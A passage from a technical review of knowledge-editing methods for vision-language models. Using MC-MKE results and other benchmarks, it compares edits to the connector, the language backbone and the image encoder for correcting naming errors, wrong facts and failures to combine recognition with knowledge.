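MC-MKE is the best source of evidence for the first two because it separates edits to names from edits to facts. Zhang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, whose connector is a Q-Former with a linear layer, and MiniGPT-v2, whose connector is a single linear layer. They fine-tuned either the connector, which they label "Vision", or the last backbone layer, using the same learning rate and 16 steps for both. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct name or one of its aliases, which is stricter than token-level scoring.

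For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues kept only facts that the models already got right, both in text and from a photo, and inserted false ones. The results therefore show what each edit changes, but not how well it repairs a real mistake.

### (a) The model names another tower

Here the model links the photo to the wrong building, but its facts about the buildings are correct. The connector is a natural place to start, because an edit there affects every question about the photo without changing answers to text-only questions. The main risk is that the model could then misidentify photos of similar buildings, for example by calling the CN Tower the Space Needle.

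The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues gave a pictured entity a new name. Locality here is the share of correct answers when the model names something else in another picture. "Facts match the new name" is how often the model also gives the right fact for the newly named entity.

| Score (%) | InstructBLIP connector | InstructBLIP backbone | MiniGPT-v2 connector | MiniGPT-v2 backbone |
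|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 89.6 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 24.1 | 78.0 | 98.1 | 93.4 |
| Other photos of the entity | 90.3 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Locality | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.4 | 0.6 |
| Facts match the new name | 38.1 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

The backbone edits were reliable but ruined nearly every other answer of the same kind. A model that gives one name to every picture would get similar scores. The learning rate of 0.0005 may be partly responsible, as it is five times the rate Huang and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5.

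Edits to MiniGPT-v2's connector had much better locality. They also generalized well to rephrased questions, as one would expect, because the connector's visual tokens don't depend on the question. InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes the question as input, and edits to it often failed when the wording changed.

Connector edits also made the model more likely to give facts that matched the new name. Repeating the name can't produce this result, because the correct answer is something else, such as a city. But small differences in this row mean little. When Zhang and colleagues applied MEND to MiniGPT-v2's connector, the edited model produced the new name only 7.6% of the time, yet gave facts that matched it in 11.4% of cases. In InstructBLIP the gap between the two sites is large enough to matter, though an edit with 0.3% locality is useless in practice.

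MEND did worse in the connector than in the backbone, as it did in MMEdit. In InstructBLIP, its reliability was 32.4% in the connector and 88.6% in the backbone. In MiniGPT-v2, the figures were 7.6% and 26.5%. Zhang and colleagues searched over the hyperparameters for each setting and found MEND very sensitive to them, especially in small modules. This supports the suspicion that poor tuning contributed to MEND's low connector score in MMEdit.

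The backbone can also repair the name. The EC-Bench results favour its earlier layers, where edits caused less confusion between entities.

The image encoder is worth editing if its features don't distinguish the two towers, because no other site can then repair the error. A probe trained on photos of both towers could test whether the features distinguish them. One photo is unlikely to be enough to repair the encoder. In the LDKE experiments on VLKEB, fine-tuning one encoder layer in Gemma 3 as a baseline worked on 90.3% of edited photos but only 34.8% of other photos of the same entities, and it changed 81% of the answers to unrelated image questions. Fine-tuning the backbone worked on every photo in both groups and changed 67% of the unrelated answers. An editor repairing the encoder should therefore use many photos of both towers and also test the repair on very different kinds of images.

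### (b) The model names the tower correctly but gives the wrong city

If the text-only answer is also wrong, the fact needs correcting in the language backbone. A vision-side edit can't change the text-only answer, and it would disturb visual tokens that currently lead to the right name.

MC-MKE seems to contradict this. When Zhang and colleagues edited facts in text, fine-tuning the connector was at least 91% reliable in both models.

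| Score (%) | InstructBLIP connector | InstructBLIP backbone | MiniGPT-v2 connector | MiniGPT-v2 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in text: reliability | 91.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| Edit in text: locality | 4.2 | 4.0 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Edit in text: also works with photo | 87.6 | 90.4 | 31.7 | 91.2 |
| Edit with photo: reliability | 84.8 | 91.7 | 99.0 | 88.5 |
| Edit with photo: locality | 2.8 | 4.9 | 73.7 | 2.0 |
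| Edit with photo: also works in text | 76.4 | 86.5 | 24.1 | 84.3 |

This is because Zhang and colleagues attached a black image to each supposedly text-only question to keep the input format the same, and the connector processed that image. In MiniGPT-v2, whose connector does not use the question, the edit must have tied the new answer to the black image's visual tokens. Without the image, the edit would have no effect. This dependence on the black image also explains why the edit carried over to real photos in only 31.7% of cases.

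The backbone edits carried over much better in both directions, but their low locality makes this hard to interpret. The expected answer is the same with and without the photo, so a model that says "Seattle" to every question about a city gets a perfect score. A backbone edit is therefore most likely to corrupt answers about other buildings, so an editor should also ask which city the CN Tower is in, with and without a photo.

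Other questions about the same photo need checking too. In M3Bench, a series of LoRA edits to the backbone broke between 89% and 97% of the previously correct answers to other questions about the edited images.

*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* points out that many earlier benchmarks contain edits that need only a change to the language model, such as replacing the word "bird" with "kite". Such benchmarks will tend to favour editing the backbone, and their results provide little evidence about recognition errors.

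### (c) The model knows the city in text but not from the photo

The model has both the binding and the fact, since it can name the building and place it in the right city, but it fails to combine them. MC-MKE can't help with this error because Zhang and colleagues removed every case in which a model failed to answer correctly from the photo.

A backbone edit can still force the right answer. MultEdit could tie "Seattle" to the key at "this building", and a gated adapter such as DualEdit could do the same without changing any weights. The text-only answer is already "Seattle", so the edit is unlikely to damage it, but the same question about another building could get "Seattle" too. The edit would also repair only one fact, so the model might still give the wrong architect or height for the same photo, although it knows both in text.

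Changing the encoder or connector could in principle help with all these facts at once by making the building recognisable in earlier layers, but there is little evidence that this would work. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, models lost about as much accuracy on entities they could identify early as on those they identified late. Training the connector on "Seattle" alone might also push the visual tokens towards that word and make the model name the building less reliably.

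Before editing the model, it makes sense to try a prompt that asks it to name the building before answering. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't affect answers to other prompts. But it doesn't always work. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, written reasoning helped LLaVA-1.5-13B with images but not LLaVA-1.5-7B.
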